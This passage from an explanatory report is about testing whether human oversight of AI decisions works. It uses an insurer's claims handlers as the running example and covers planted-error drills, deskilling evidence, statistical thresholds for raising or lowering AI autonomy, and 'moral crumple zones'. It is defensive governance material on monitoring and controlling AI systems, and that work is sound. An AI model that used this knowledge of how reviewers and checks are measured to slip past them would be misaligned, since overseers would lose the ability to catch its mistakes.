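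Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations run such tests regularly, much as they send staff fake phishing emails. The insurer might plant errors in the AI's advice on a few claims, stop any wrong payment before it goes out, and tell the handler afterwards. If nobody could stop the harm in time, Hunter and colleagues would run the drill only in a training environment. They report no trial results, and warn that staff might become anxious or start rejecting good advice.

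Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. No system caught seven of the errors, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information. So a drill for handlers should sometimes leave out a relevant exclusion as well as insert a wrong figure. The insurer must also count false alarms, which Litvak did not, because a handler who objects to everything will catch every planted error. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, so that handlers don't search harder than usual. If a handler catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

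When software screens the work before a person does, the organisation should measure how many planted errors get past both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for AI companies and notes that none has published such a test of its human reviewers.

Time per case is easy to record, but a fast reviewer may be skilled or may not be reading. The organisation has to weigh the time spent reviewing against the errors it prevents. In a test of AI reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assigned 27 minutes to a full check and 600 to a missed error. If the full check catches every error, it is worth doing when more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contain one. The insurer can do the same calculation for its handlers, and should include the time later spent correcting mistakes.

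Appeals and reversals come from real cases, but only from customers who object. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 customers appeal and 40 win. At least 4% of the refusals were then wrong, but the insurer learns nothing about the 900 customers who didn't appeal. Customers don't appeal against overpayments either. The insurer should therefore have senior handlers decide a random sample of refusals and payments again without seeing the original outcomes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording when each mistake in AI-generated research work was found. This would help here too, because a mistake that a handler catches at review does much less harm than one a customer discovers months later.

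### Performance when the AI is withdrawn

An arrangement can score well on all these measures while the people in it lose the skill to work without the AI. The insurer can check for this by giving each handler a few claims a month with the AI switched off and comparing her results with her earlier ones on claims of similar difficulty. If the AI normally settles the simple claims, the test should include some of those too, because otherwise a fall in her accuracy may only reflect harder claims.

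Some evidence suggests that skills do decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

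In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues let high-school students practise maths with an ordinary chatbot. These students did better than others while practising, but 17% worse in an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, which suggests that limiting what an AI may recommend can protect people's skills even if it doesn't make their immediate work more accurate.

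Most experiments are too short to detect such losses of skill, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 results don't establish what happens to skills over time. How much a loss matters depends on what the organisation still needs people to do. If handlers must catch the AI's mistakes or take over when it fails, the safeguard depends partly on how accurate they are without the AI's help.

### Raising or lowering an autonomy level

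GitLab, a software company, advises customers to set a success rate "over enough instances" before they give an AI agent more autonomy, but doesn't say how many are enough. That depends on how rare the errors need to be.

Suppose the AI has handled 300 claims without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The clean record therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. For any record without errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

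| Cases with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the AI settles 50,000 claims a year, 300 tested claims without an error are compatible with about 500 mistakes a year. The calculation assumes that somebody checked every case properly and that future claims resemble the tested ones. Good results on 300 burst-pipe claims therefore don't justify letting the AI settle subsidence claims, and a new model needs its own full test.

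GitLab also suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output, but the insurer should count correct results instead, because inattentive reviewers accept errors too. Before the insurer raises the AI's level of authority, it can have the AI record what it would have decided while handlers continue to settle the claims. This measures the AI's accuracy without risk to customers, but it doesn't show how handlers will behave once they see fewer claims.

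A higher level is justified if the AI's plausible error rate is below a limit the insurer set beforehand, the new arrangement does at least as well as the old one in a direct comparison, and staff can still detect and undo mistakes. The insurer needs less evidence to lower a level. If it allowed an error rate of 1% and finds eight mistakes in the first 300 claims, it should lower the level, since a system that met the limit would make that many mistakes only about 1% of the time. One serious mistake of a kind the limits were meant to prevent is also enough to suspend the permission while someone investigates.

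A poor result doesn't always call for a lower level. The test should show which setting to change.

| Finding | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Overrides are mostly right on one type of claim | Return that type to handlers |
| Overrides are mostly wrong | Train handlers, let only those with a good record override, or let the AI decide if the law allows |
| Handlers copy AI errors that they avoid when working alone | Keep the decision right where it is and limit the advice |
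| Handlers are getting worse without the AI | Give them regular claims to settle unaided |

### Responsibility without control

An arrangement can also fail by making a person answerable for results she couldn't affect. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing.

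Poland's public employment service shows how this can happen in an office. People Managing People, drawing on a brief by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. The categories determined what help people received. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no guidance on when an override was justified. Some managers discouraged overrides or banned them. An accuracy test might not have revealed the problem, because an algorithm that is usually right scores well whether or not anyone can correct it.

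The insurer can look for the same failure in its own records. For each serious mistake it attributes to a handler, it should ask whether she had the information to notice the error, the time to read it and a practical way to choose differently. If she usually lacked any of these, she is not working as a safeguard, and disciplining or retraining her won't prevent the next mistake. The insurer should either give her real control or stop counting her signature as a check.
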